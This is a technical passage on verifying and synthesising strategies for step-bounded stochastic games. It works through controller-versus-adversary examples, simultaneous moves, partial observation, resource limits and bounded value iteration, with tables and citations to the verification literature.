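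The argument assumes that only one player has a choice in each state. For games with simultaneous moves, Kwiatkowska and colleagues replace the maximum or minimum with the value of a small matrix game, and the strategies they extract may need to randomise.

One could also draw every possible course of play as a tree of depth k and work from its leaves to its root. The recursion gives the same answer without building the tree, because all histories that reach the same state with the same number of steps left have the same value. If each state has two actions with two possible outcomes each, the tree for k = 20 has 4²⁰ branches, more than a trillion. For such a game with four states, the program stores 84 values.

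### Extracting and storing the strategies

The array choice already contains both optimal strategies, but a player has to look up each move by the number of steps left. In *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2019) index the rule for extracting a single decision-maker's strategy by steps taken, so with a horizon of n, the i-th decision compares actions using the values for n − i steps left. With k = 7, the first decision thus uses V₆. Indexing by steps left is more convenient because one table then works for every deadline up to k.

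A controller that may lose count of the steps is safer underestimating the time left than overestimating it. For k = 4, a clock that runs one step too high shows three steps when play returns to s0 with two left, so the controller plays careful instead of fast. A stalling adversary then holds the probability of success to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, compared with the 0.64 that a correct clock guarantees. If the clock shows one step too few, the controller follows an optimal strategy for k − 1 steps, which secures at least Vₖ₋₁. That is still 0.64 for k = 4, and it is 0.6 for k = 3.

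When there is a deadline, the controller can choose any of the tied actions, because the proof works for any action with the best sum. Suppose s0 had a third action, wait, that stays in s0 for one step. With four steps left, wait would be worth V₃(s0) = 0.64, the same as careful. The controller could choose wait and still have time for the three-step plan. Without a deadline, wait would tie with careful at every step, and a controller that always chose wait would never reach g.

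For a single decision-maker, Balaji and colleagues state that a strategy is optimal exactly when it takes a maximising action at each state and number of steps left. In a game, this rule is sufficient for an optimal guarantee but not necessary. With k = 9, a controller that plays fast instead of careful with three steps left still secures 0.7 from the start. The adversary would have to stall three times to exploit the weaker choice, and each stall risks an immediate success for the controller. Both strategies give the same guarantee from the start, but the recorded strategy also does as well as possible after the adversary has made a mistake.

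A full strategy table stores one action for each state and each number of steps left. A program that only has to return Vₖ needs less memory, because it can discard all but the latest two lists of values. A controller can also store the lists of values instead of the actions and recompute the best action at each move, but then it needs the transition probabilities at run time.

Tables for large games can be very repetitive, so compression is worthwhile. In their work on symbolic verification, Kwiatkowska and colleagues stored strategies as decision diagrams, which are graphs that keep a single copy of any repeated part. For a model of investors in a futures market with about 4 million states, the diagram took 0.3 MB and an ordinary table took 15.5 MB. Those strategies had no deadline, and an uncompressed table of the same kind for a limit of 100 steps would take about 1.5 GB.

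In the example, two rules can replace the table. The controller plays careful if at least three steps are left, and the adversary stalls if at most five are left. Some games have no such thresholds. For example, suppose the controller chooses once between states y and z. From y, play reaches g after two steps with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to y. From z, play moves in one step to g with probability 1/4 or to y with probability 3/4.

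| Steps left after the choice | Value of y | Value of z | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | z |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | y |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.625 | z |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.625 | y |

The better choice keeps alternating however far away the deadline is. Such cycles can be much longer. *Strategy complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision processes and simple stochastic games* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2012) proves a sub-exponential lower bound on the period of optimal strategies.

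A controller that accepts a small loss needs less memory. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen show that, in a game with n states, a counter-based strategy needs memory of size at most log log(1/ε) + n + 1 to come within ε of the optimal value. This bound does not depend on the step limit k, and they show that it is the best possible up to a constant factor. In the table above, the two choices differ by 0.25 near the deadline, but the difference shrinks towards zero as more steps remain, so a controller could ignore the alternation when it is far from the deadline and lose very little.

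The step count can also be stored in the state. Ujma gives every state a counter from 0 to the step limit b, which multiplies the number of states by b + 1. Target states remain targets at every counter value, and any other state is treated as a failure once its counter reaches b. An unbounded query on this larger game then has the same answer as the bounded query on the original, and a memoryless strategy in the larger game is a step-dependent strategy in the original.

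In the example with a limit of three steps, the enlarged game has 16 states, and play from s0 can reach ten of them. Ujma's method explores a model by simulating runs, so it may visit only a small part of the enlarged game. Kwiatkowska and colleagues enlarge the game in the same way in their work on games with simultaneous moves, when one side's goal has a deadline and the other's does not.

According to PRISM's manual page *Strategies*, a simple export lists one action per state, which suits a memoryless strategy. For a step-bounded property, PRISM generates a strategy with an additional memory value, and the manual recommends exporting the model that results from applying the strategy, since this also shows how the memory changes. The state numbers in this export refer to the enlarged model, which the user can export separately, so matching them to the original states gives the wrong actions.

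### Playing without the clock

Without a deadline, memoryless deterministic strategies suffice for both players, as Ujma notes. In the example, "always careful" is then optimal. The controller reaches g with probability 0.7 if the adversary strikes and with probability 1 if the adversary stalls forever, so "always careful" guarantees 0.7, compared with 0.6 for "always fast".

With three steps, the same strategy guarantees only a 0.1 probability of reaching g. If the adversary stalls, play is usually back in s0 with one step left, and the controller wastes that step on another careful move. The step-dependent strategy chooses the fast move at that point and guarantees 0.64. The next table gives the probability that each controller can guarantee from s0.

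| Step limit k | Step-dependent strategy | Always fast | Always careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.271 |
| 18 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.613 |
| 24 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

To compute the last two columns, the program uses the fixed action in s0 instead of taking a maximum. "Always careful" needs 24 steps to secure what the step-dependent strategy secures in seven.

A controller that does not track the remaining steps cannot make up for this by randomising. If it plays careful with the same probability p at every visit to s0, a stalling adversary holds the probability of success within three steps to 0.6 + 0.04p − 0.54p². The best choice is p = 1/27, which guarantees about 0.6007. With a small p, the controller loses most of the benefit of playing careful early, but a large p makes it likely to play careful late, when the move is useless.

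The adversary also needs to know how many steps remain to play optimally. Always striking is optimal without a deadline, but with a limit of three steps it lets the controller succeed with probability 0.7, compared with 0.64 under optimal play. Always stalling is optimal for step limits up to k = 6. At k = 7 it lets the controller succeed with probability 0.7084, compared with 0.7 under optimal play, and the gap grows with the step limit.

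For a single decision-maker, there is a limit to how much worse a strategy can do by ignoring the number of steps left. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, once the horizon is long enough, some memoryless strategy comes within a factor of exp(O(|S| log |S|)) of the best step-dependent one, where |S| is the number of states. The factor does not grow with the horizon, which is useful in learning theory, but it is a very weak guarantee for a particular controller. Since exp(|S| log |S|) equals |S| to the power |S|, or 256 for four states, the bound allows a memoryless controller's probability of success to be close to zero.

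### The recursion for safety

To find the worst-case probability of entering an unsafe state, the controller minimises and the adversary maximises. Let Rⱼ(s) be this risk with j steps left. It is 1 in every unsafe state. In all other states R₀(s) = 0, and for j ≥ 1:

- Rⱼ(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · Rⱼ₋₁(s′) if the controller owns s;
- Rⱼ(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · Rⱼ₋₁(s′) if the adversary owns s.

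The earlier proof applies with the players exchanged, and the same symmetry means that a tool needs only one of the two recursions. Chen and colleagues leave out the second and obtain its values by exchanging the coalition with the remaining players. In the program above, this means giving each state to the other player and making the unsafe states the target.

| Steps left j | fast | careful | Rⱼ(s0) | strike | stall | Rⱼ(c) |
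|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.3 |

From s0, the risk is 0 for k = 1 and 0.3 for every k ≥ 2. The controller achieves this risk by always playing careful and the adversary by always striking, so for this objective neither needs to track the number of steps left. A program can also compute the guaranteed probability of safety, 0.7, directly by starting with 1 in every safe state, holding unsafe states at 0, and letting the controller maximise.

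The strategy with the lowest risk is a poor one for reaching the goal. For k = 3, the three controllers compare as follows.

| Controller | Guaranteed probability of reaching g | Worst-case probability of entering u |
|---|---|---|
| always careful | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| careful, then fast with one step left | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| always fast | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Changing the last move from careful to fast raises the worst-case risk by 0.06 and the guaranteed probability of success by 0.54. The "always fast" strategy is worse than the step-dependent strategy on both measures.

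The two numbers for "always careful" come from different adversaries. An adversary who strikes causes the risk of 0.3, but the controller then reaches g with probability 0.7. An adversary who stalls holds success to 0.1, but never sends play to u within three steps. No adversary produces both 0.1 and 0.3, so the remaining 0.6 is not the probability of being undecided. For the step-dependent strategy, a stalling adversary produces both worst cases, so 0.64 and 0.36 add up to 1.

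### Carrying a budget instead of a clock

If each state has a cost and the query limits the total, the recursion keeps track of the remaining budget instead of the remaining steps. Let B(s, x) be the guaranteed value in state s with budget x left, and let r(s) be the cost of s:

- B(s, x) = 1 if s is a target state;
- B(s, x) = 0 if s is unsafe and not a target state, or if x is less than r(s) and s is not a target state;
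- otherwise, B(s, x) is the maximum or minimum over actions a, depending on the owner of s, of Σ P(s, a, s′) · B(s′, x − r(s)).

When s0 costs 1 and all other states are free, so that only the controller's moves count, the values are as follows.

| Budget x | B(s0, x) | B(c, x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.676 |
| 3 | 0.676 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Limiting the controller to x moves gives the same value from s0 as limiting the game to 2x − 1 steps, because the adversary moves once between consecutive controller moves.

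The amount of budget each state uses also affects when an action becomes worthwhile. If passing through c used 3 units instead of none, careful would be better than fast for budgets of 5 or more, because it needs 1 unit for the first visit to s0, 3 for c, and 1 for a final fast move. The optimal strategy depends on the state and the remaining budget, and does not need to depend on how many steps have passed.

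States that use none of the budget complicate the order of computation. If c is such a state, B(c, x) depends on B(s0, x) at the same budget, so the program has to compute B(s0, x) first. If these states form a cycle, no such order exists, and the program has to solve a game without a deadline at each budget level.

The method also needs a finite set of possible budgets. Chen and colleagues multiply fractional costs by the least common multiple of their denominators. For example, costs of 0.5 and 0.75 with a budget of 10 become 2 and 3 with a budget of 40, which requires 41 budget levels. Like a step counter, the budget can be made part of the state, which turns the bounded query into an unbounded one on a larger but still finite game. Because costs are attached to states, a controller that observes the state can track the spending itself.

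## Deciding what the adversary may see, do and when it moves

The backward recursion assumes that players move one at a time, that the player who owns a state can always take any action in it, and that both players see everything. A real opponent may act at the same time as the controller, run short of a resource, or see only part of the system. These details can change the guaranteed value from 0 to 1, so the designer has to settle them before computing anything.

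### Who moves first

Suppose the controller and the adversary each pick left or right once, and the controller is safe if the picks differ. For example, the controller might be a radio transmitter choosing between two channels, and the adversary a jammer that can block one of them.

| Order of moves | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|
| adversary second, having seen the controller's pick | 0 |
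| both at once | 0.5 |
| adversary first, with its pick visible to the controller | 1 |

An adversary who moves second copies the controller's pick. Tossing a coin does not help the controller, because the adversary sees the result before moving. If both move at once, the controller can toss a coin to stay safe with probability at least 0.5 whatever the adversary does, and the adversary can toss a coin to keep that probability from exceeding 0.5.

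This does not contradict determinacy, which concerns the order in which players announce their strategies. Changing the order of their moves produces a different game. When the adversary moves second, its strategy is a rule such as "copy the controller's pick", and announcing that rule in advance leaves the value at 0.

*Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties* (Santos, 2020) compares models in which players take turns with models in which they move simultaneously, using several systems. In the models of radio jamming and intrusion detection, taking turns made the game trivial, because whoever moved second could pick a winning reply. But in a model of one investor and a market that can bar the investor from trading, moving simultaneously gave the investor no advantage over taking turns. The market sees the share prices, so it can work out when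 investing is best without seeing the investor's decision.

Adding a second investor changed this result. Investors who cash in during the same month earn less, so a hostile rival wants to match the first investor's timing. Over three months, the first investor could guarantee an expected profit of 3.75 when the players took turns and about 4.33 when they moved simultaneously. The first investor invests immediately in the turn-based game, but does so with a probability of only about 0.49 in the simultaneous game, so the rival cannot predict the timing.

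A turn-based model can also hide a weakness. Santos modelled service providers who warn each other about users who do not pay. In the turn-based version, each purchase ended before the next began. A user who could approach several providers at once obtained more unpaid services before the warnings spread.

If both players' choices in a round take effect together, two turn-based games bound the value of the simultaneous game. Letting the adversary move second in every round gives a lower bound, and letting the controller move second gives an upper bound. Each round then takes two moves, so the step limit doubles. For the left-or-right game the bounds are 0 and 1, which are uninformative. When the bounds are close together, the order of moves hardly matters and a turn-based model is enough.

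### Solving a game with simultaneous moves

When both players act in every state, the transition probability P(s, a, b, s′) depends on the controller's action a and the adversary's action b. With j rounds left, each pair of actions has a probability of success

Z(a, b) = Σ P(s, a, b, s′) · Vⱼ₋₁(s′).

These numbers form a matrix game, in which the controller picks a row, the adversary picks a column, and the entry is the controller's probability of success. The value of this matrix game takes the place of the maximum or minimum in the recursion. If xₐ is the probability that the controller picks a, a linear program finds the value: maximise v subject to

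- v ≤ Σ xₐ · Z(a, b), summed over a, for every adversary action b;
- xₐ ≥ 0 for every a, and the xₐ add up to 1.

The first condition ensures that the controller achieves a probability of at least v against every column. The adversary cannot do better by randomising, since that only averages the columns. In the left-or-right game, the conditions are v ≤ x_right and v ≤ x_left, so the solution is v = x_left = x_right = 0.5. Solving a matrix game takes polynomial time, as *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) notes. The program has to solve one for each state in each round, and it stores a probability distribution instead of a single action.

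The best mixture can depend on how many rounds are left. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, describe a player who hides behind a hill and wants to get home without being hit by an opponent's only snowball. In each round the player hides or runs while the opponent throws or waits. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, use a version in which a wasted throw counts at once as getting home. Without the chance of slipping that they also include, the matrix with n rounds left is:

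| | throw | wait |
|---|---|---|
| run | 0 | 1 |
| hide | 1 | Vₙ₋₁ |

A player who runs with probability x succeeds with probability 1 − x if the opponent throws and x + (1 − x)Vₙ₋₁ if the opponent waits. Setting these equal gives Vₙ = 1/(2 − Vₙ₋₁). Starting from V₀ = 0, the values are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so Vₙ = n/(n + 1), and the player should run with probability 1/(n + 1). With nine rounds left, the player runs with probability 0.1 and gets home with probability 0.9. A deterministic strategy cannot guarantee any positive probability of success, because the opponent can throw in the round in which the player runs.

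As n grows, the value approaches 1. Without a deadline it is 1, but no strategy attains it, because the player has to run at some point and the opponent might throw just then. With a deadline, each player has finitely many deterministic strategies, so the game is equivalent to one very large matrix game, in which both players have optimal strategies. Computing the value of a game without a deadline requires a stopping rule. Eisentraut, Křetínský and Rotar (2019) proposed one in *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games*, but Grobelna and colleagues later found that it can fail to converge when play can circle among a set of states, and they supplied a corrected method.

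Guarantees of this kind hold only if the adversary doesn't know the result of the controller's current random draw, though it may know the probabilities. An adversary that can predict the random number generator effectively moves second, which lowers the guaranteed probability in the left-or-right game from 0.5 to 0.

### Limited resources

In the running example, the adversary can stall as often as it likes. Suppose instead that each stall uses up a device, and the adversary has only one. The state must then include a counter of remaining stalls, and when the counter is 0, the adversary's only move in c is to strike. This splits s0 and c into two states each, so the game grows from four states to six.

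| Steps left j | s0, no stalls left | c, no stalls left | s0, one stall left | c, one stall left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When the adversary stalls, play moves from the copy of the game with one stall left to the copy with none. With four steps left in c, for example, stalling gives the controller 0.1 + 0.9 × V₃(s0, no stalls left) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73. Striking gives the controller 0.7, so the adversary strikes. The controller's careful move with five steps left is therefore worth 0.7, compared with 0.676 when stalls are unlimited.

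The limit helps because optimal play over five steps used two stalls. If the adversary has two stalls, the five-step value is 0.676 again.

Many real limits on the adversary depend on its past moves, which the state has to record. The market in Santos's investor model cannot bar an investor two months in a row, so the state records whether it did so last month. In the snowball game, the opponent can throw only once. If the number of throws were unlimited, the opponent would throw every round, and the player's guaranteed probability of getting home would be 0 for every n.

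If a budget is wrong, the controller can do much worse than its guarantee. With four steps, a limit of one stall raises the guaranteed value from 0.64 to 0.7. The controller achieves this by playing careful twice, relying on the adversary being unable to stall again after one stall. If the adversary has a second stall, the controller succeeds with probability only 0.19, as it did earlier with a clock that ran one step too high. A budget therefore needs a physical or contractual reason behind it, and a record of past behaviour is not enough.

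### What the players can see

In the standard model, both players see the current state, the whole history and the number of steps left. If the real adversary sees less, the computed value is still a valid guarantee, because extra information only gives the adversary more strategies. But the guarantee may be far too low. In the left-or-right game, an adversary who picks second without seeing the controller's pick is in the same position as one who picks at the same time, so the correct value is 0.5, but the standard model gives 0.

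Sometimes the missing information makes no difference. In the running example, an adversary who knows the step limit but loses count of the steps can still hold the controller to the same value. It always stalls if the limit is 6 or less and always strikes if the limit is greater than 6.

The error is more dangerous when the controller is the player that sees less, because the standard model then gives a probability that the controller cannot achieve. If the adversary picks first in the left-or-right game, the result depends on the controller's sensor.

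| What the controller sees of the adversary's pick | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|
| the pick itself | 1 |
| a reading that is correct with probability 0.8 | 0.8 |
| a reading that the adversary chooses | 0.5 |
| nothing | 0.5 |

The standard model returns 1 in every row. A controller with limited sight may also need a longer memory. With three independent readings of the same pick, a controller that follows the majority is correct with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, compared with 0.8 for one that remembers only the latest reading.

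A single decision-maker with imperfect sensors faces a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The usual method tracks a belief, the probability of each possible state given the readings so far. In a game, the correct belief depends on the adversary's strategy. After a reading of "left" from the sensor that is correct with probability 0.8, the probability that the adversary picked left is 0.8 if it picks evenly, but 0 if it always picks right. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) points out that a POMDP cannot represent an adversary that chooses what the controller observes, because a POMDP's observation probabilities are fixed.

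Acting on private information can also reveal it. Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021), in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study attackers and defenders whose actions are public but whose knowledge of the system differs. For instance, a defender who rushes to guard one server out of ten shows the attacker which server matters. The defender's best early move may therefore make less use of what the defender knows.

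A step limit keeps these problems solvable in principle. Only finitely many sequences of readings can occur, so each player has finitely many deterministic strategies and the game has a value. But the number of strategies can be enormous. A controller that gets one of two readings before each of ten decisions has to plan for 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰ = 2,046 sequences of readings, so with two actions it has 2²⁰⁴⁶ deterministic strategies.

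*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares control problems without an adversary, for step limits smaller than the number of states. The problem can be solved in polynomial time with full observation, but it is PSPACE-complete with partial observation, so a polynomial-time method probably does not exist. The paper proves that the problem is NEXP-complete for a team of two or more whose members see different things, which rules out a polynomial-time method.

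With an adversary, the recursion over states no longer works, because a player's choice depends on a history that the opponent cannot see. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) recovers a form of dynamic programming by replacing the state with a probability distribution over hidden states and both players' histories. Neither player observes this distribution during play, but a planner can compute with it beforehand. The paper's algorithm finds strategies within a chosen ε of optimal on standard test problems.

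Without a deadline, some of these questions are undecidable. One is finding an optimal strategy for a POMDP over an infinite horizon, as *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2014), in *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies*, consider a controller with partial observation against an adversary who sees everything. For parity objectives, which can require something to happen infinitely often, it is undecidable whether the controller can succeed with probability 1, but the question is decidable in exponential time if the controller may use only finite memory. Reachability is easier. Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2008), in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, proved that either one player can win with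 probability 1 or both can guarantee a positive probability of winning, and that an algorithm can decide which.

Work on verification tools has concentrated on the fully observed case. In 2023, Parker noted steady progress on POMDPs but much less work on partially observable games. A designer can avoid the hardest part by proposing a controller that uses only the readings it will have in operation. Once that controller is fixed, an adversary who sees everything faces an ordinary MDP whose states include the controller's memory. Computing the worst case is then routine, although finding the best such controller remains hard.

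### Several adversaries

The coalition operator turns all the opposing players into one player, who sees everything that any of them sees and has a single aim. If each opponent sees the full state, merging them does not lower the guaranteed value, because once the controller's strategy is fixed, the opponents have a deterministic best reply, and each can carry out its part without communicating.

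Merging the opponents does change what they can enforce without knowing the controller's strategy. Suppose the controller picks left or right, and two attackers succeed only if both pick the controller's side at the same moment. If they share a coin toss that the controller cannot see, they can enforce success with probability 0.5. If they toss separate coins, they can enforce only 0.25, because half the time they pick different sides. The controller still cannot guarantee a probability of safety above 0.5, since attackers who know that it picks evenly can agree in advance to go left. Determinacy fails for attackers who cannot coordinate their randomness, because the controller can guarantee only 0.5 but the attackers can hold it only to 0.75.

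If the attackers see different parts of the system, merging them into one player combines information that they do not share, so the computed value may be too low. Merging the controllers in the same way is too optimistic. Two robots pushing a box together may have no time to exchange what they see, so they may be unable to carry out a strategy computed for one merged player.

### Random and self-interested opponents

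A designer with reliable data can replace the adversary with fixed probabilities, as in the earlier example of an opponent who strikes 95 times in 100. If the opponent's aims only partly conflict with the controller's, the usual tool is a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own.

In the running example with k = 2, a hostile adversary stalls in c, so the controller plays fast and guarantees a probability of 0.6 of reaching g. Suppose instead that the opponent only wants play to enter u and does not care whether it reaches g. In c with one step left, striking reaches u with probability 0.3 and stalling with probability 0, so the opponent strikes. The controller can then play careful and reach g with probability 0.7.

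If the designer has misjudged the opponent's aim and the opponent stalls, careful succeeds with probability only 0.1. Careful is the better choice on average only if the designer is more than 5/6 sure of the opponent's aim, since 0.7 × 5/6 + 0.1 × 1/6 = 0.6. The opponent also has a reason to appear hostile, because play enters u with probability 0.4 under fast, which is better for the opponent than the 0.3 it gets after careful. If the controller believes a threat to stall, "fast" and "stall" also form a Nash equilibrium. Backward induction excludes this equilibrium because carrying out the threat would hurt the opponent once play was in c.

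Modelling participants as self-interested matters most when worst-case analysis gives no useful bound. Santos analysed a protocol in which three participants each hold a share of a secret and need all three shares to learn it. Each tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability α, and is supposed to send its share on heads. A hostile participant could always withhold its share, so the guaranteed probability that everyone learns the secret is 0 for every α.

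A selfish participant behaves differently. Suppose it values learning the secret alone at 2, everyone learning it at 1, and nobody learning it at 0. When the protocol tells this participant to send its share, the other two have tossed either two heads or two tails. Withholding the share gains 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, an average of 2α²/(α² + (1 − α)²). This exceeds 1 only if α > 0.5, so a designer can remove the incentive to cheat by keeping α below 0.5. In Santos's model, when one participant sometimes failed at random, cheating was already beneficial for α above 0.4.

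Santos argues that strict hostility is too strong an assumption in many settings, because rational agents may do better by cooperating. For example, two robots crossing a grid in opposite directions both reach their goals more often if neither tries to block the other. A worst-case analysis would make each robot plan for the other to collide with it deliberately, and might rule out a design that works well in practice.

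A worst-case bound doesn't depend on assumed payoffs, as an equilibrium does, or on assumed frequencies, as an average does, so it holds even if those assumptions are wrong. De Alfaro and colleagues stress that winning means defeating every opposing strategy, however unlikely the opponent is to choose it. This is the right standard when opponents can learn or when a single failure would be very harmful.

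The designer can also compute how much success against the usual opponent, who strikes 95 times in 100, must be given up to keep the guarantee. With k = 2, a controller that plays careful with probability p guarantees 0.6 − 0.5p and succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.07p against the usual opponent. Each 0.01 gained against that opponent lowers the guarantee by about 0.07, which is a poor exchange unless the data are very good. With k = 3 there is no such trade-off. Playing careful first and fast on a return to s0 guarantees 0.64 against any adversary and gives 0.697 against the usual opponent, while "always fast" gives 0.6 in both cases.

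## Choosing the step limit and relating it to play without one

Some step limits come from a real deadline or the length of a mission. Others stand in for "eventually" or "always", because a designer who wants to know whether a robot will ever arrive still has to give the program a step limit. To use such a limit safely, the designer needs to know how the value with the limit relates to the value without one.

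### Bounds in one direction

Every path that reaches the target within k steps also reaches it within k + 1 steps, so for each pair of strategies, the probability of reaching the target never falls as k grows. The guaranteed value therefore never falls either. The guaranteed probability of staying safe never rises, because a longer path has more chances to enter an unsafe state. The values from s0 in the running example are as follows.

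| Step limit k | Guaranteed value of F≤k g | Guaranteed value of G≤k (not u) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.676 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| none | 0.7 | 0.7 |

As k grows, Vₖ(s) rises to the value without a step limit. To prove this, let L(s) be the number that Vₖ(s) approaches, and treat target states as absorbing. Since each state has finitely many actions, L satisfies the equations of the recursion, so L(s) is the maximum or minimum over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · L(s′). Suppose the adversary always takes an action that minimises this sum. Then the expected value of L at the current state cannot rise from one step to the next, whatever the controller does. L is 1 in target states, so the probability of having reached the target by step n is at most L(s) for every n, and so is the probability of ever reaching it. The value without a step limit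 is therefore at most L(s). It is also at least L(s), because it is at least Vₖ(s) for every k. The same argument with the players exchanged shows that the bounded risk of entering an unsafe state rises to the unbounded risk, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls to its value without a step limit.

A bounded reachability value is thus a lower bound on eventual reachability, and a bounded safety value is an upper bound on lasting safety. Neither gives a bound in the other direction. For instance, when the controller always plays careful and the adversary always stalls, success is certain eventually but unlikely within two steps. If a system stays safe for 100 steps with probability 0.999, its probability of lasting safety could be anything from 0 to 0.999.

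A controller that follows its optimal k-step reachability strategy and then acts arbitrarily still reaches the target eventually with probability at least Vₖ. An optimal k-step safety strategy gives no such guarantee for play without a step limit, because it does not specify what the controller does after step k.

### Slow convergence and misleading plateaus

In one example, a process tosses a fair coin at each step and succeeds when it gets 20 heads in a row. Each head moves it one state forward, and each tail sends it back to the start. It eventually succeeds with probability 1, but takes 2²¹ − 2 steps on average, or about 2.1 million. The probability of success is about 0.0005 within 1,000 steps, passes one half after about 1.45 million steps, and passes 0.95 after about 6.3 million.

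A common rule stops the computation when values barely change between rounds, but the result can be far below the true probability because many more small increases may follow. Suppose the program stops once no state's value changes by more than 10⁻⁶ in a round. In round 20 only the start state's value changes, from 0 to 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.00000095, so the program stops and reports that value, although the true probability is 1. With the same tolerance applied to relative change, it stops after about 820,000 rounds and reports roughly 0.32.

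This happens with real tools. *Value iteration for simple stochastic games* (Eisentraut, Kelmendi and colleagues, 2022) describes running several model checkers on a similar chain, which Haddad and Monmege had built to make this kind of rule fail. PRISM reported a probability of 0.35 when the correct value was 0.9, and it printed no warning.

### An adversary misled by a short limit

A short limit can also give the wrong strategy. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, describe a game with two non-absorbing states. In the first, the controller can take action a, which reaches the target with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good, or action b, which leads to the second state. There the adversary has two actions of its own:

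- a reaches the target with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in permanent failure;
- b reaches the target with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays in the same state.

Without a step limit, the adversary should take a, because if it always took b, play would eventually reach the target with probability 1. But Asadi and colleagues point out that b is optimal for every limit up to 100 steps.

The recursion gives the exact switching point. With j steps left, taking b every time lets the controller succeed with probability 1 − 0.999ʲ, so b is better for the adversary as long as 0.999ʲ > 0.2, or j < ln 0.2 / ln 0.999 ≈ 1,608.6. The adversary should therefore take b with up to 1,608 steps left and a with 1,609 or more. With 100 steps left in the second state, the guaranteed value is about 0.095, compared with 0.8 without a limit. An engineer who used the 100-step attack to test a controller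 over long missions would be testing it against the strategy that is worst for the adversary.

### A sufficient horizon

Asadi and colleagues use the expected conditional distance to determine how long a horizon has to be. They study players who learn an unknown game through a simulator, and a horizon of known length makes that problem finite. For a given adversary strategy, they consider the controller strategies that maximise the probability of eventually reaching the target, and take the smallest average number of steps any of these needs to reach it, counting only the plays that do. The expected conditional distance is the largest such average over all adversary strategies.

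The definition has to include bad adversary strategies. Under optimal play, the game above ends after one move, and five simpler definitions that the paper considers all give 1 or 2, which does not show that a horizon of 100 is too short. If the adversary always takes b, however, the controller's best reply is to enter the second state and wait there, which takes 1 + 1,000 steps on average, so the expected conditional distance is 1,001.

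A truncation result follows from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean D exceeds D/ε with probability at most ε. Suppose the expected conditional distance is at most D. Then against every adversary strategy, the controller has a best reply whose successful plays take at most D steps on average, so stopping play after D/ε steps lowers the probability of success by at most ε. The controller can therefore reply to any adversary strategy so as to succeed within D/ε steps with probability at least the unbounded value minus ε, and by determinacy the controller can guarantee this probability. Asadi and colleagues use D + 1 in place of D to cover cases where there is no fastest best reply.

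In the running example, the slowest adversary always stalls, so each two-step round succeeds with probability 0.1 and the expected conditional distance is 20. The result guarantees an error of at most 0.01 after 21/0.01 = 2,100 steps, but the value is already exact after seven.

The result also assumes a known bound on the distance. The distance is always finite, unlike the expected time in a stochastic shortest-path problem, which counts plays that never arrive as infinitely long. Asadi and colleagues give the general bound (1/p)ⁿ for a game with n states and smallest non-zero transition probability p. For the running example, this is 10,000 instead of 20. For the coin-tossing chain, which has 21 states, it is 2²¹, only two steps more than the true average. A better general bound would therefore have to use more information about the game than n and p.

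### A second sequence from above

A program can measure its error while it runs if it also computes an upper bound on the unbounded value, which bounded safety provides. A state is hopeless if no path leads from it to the target. If target states are absorbing, a path that reaches the target never visits a hopeless state, so the guaranteed probability of avoiding hopeless states for k steps is at least the guaranteed probability of eventually reaching the target.

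The upper sequence uses the same recursion as the lower one but starts from 1 in every state that is not hopeless. The first table in this section contains both bounds, because u is the only hopeless state. After three steps, the value without a limit lies between 0.64 and 0.7. After seven steps, both bounds are 0.7 and the program can stop with an exact answer. In general, it stops when the bounds differ by less than a chosen precision. This method is called bounded value iteration or interval iteration.

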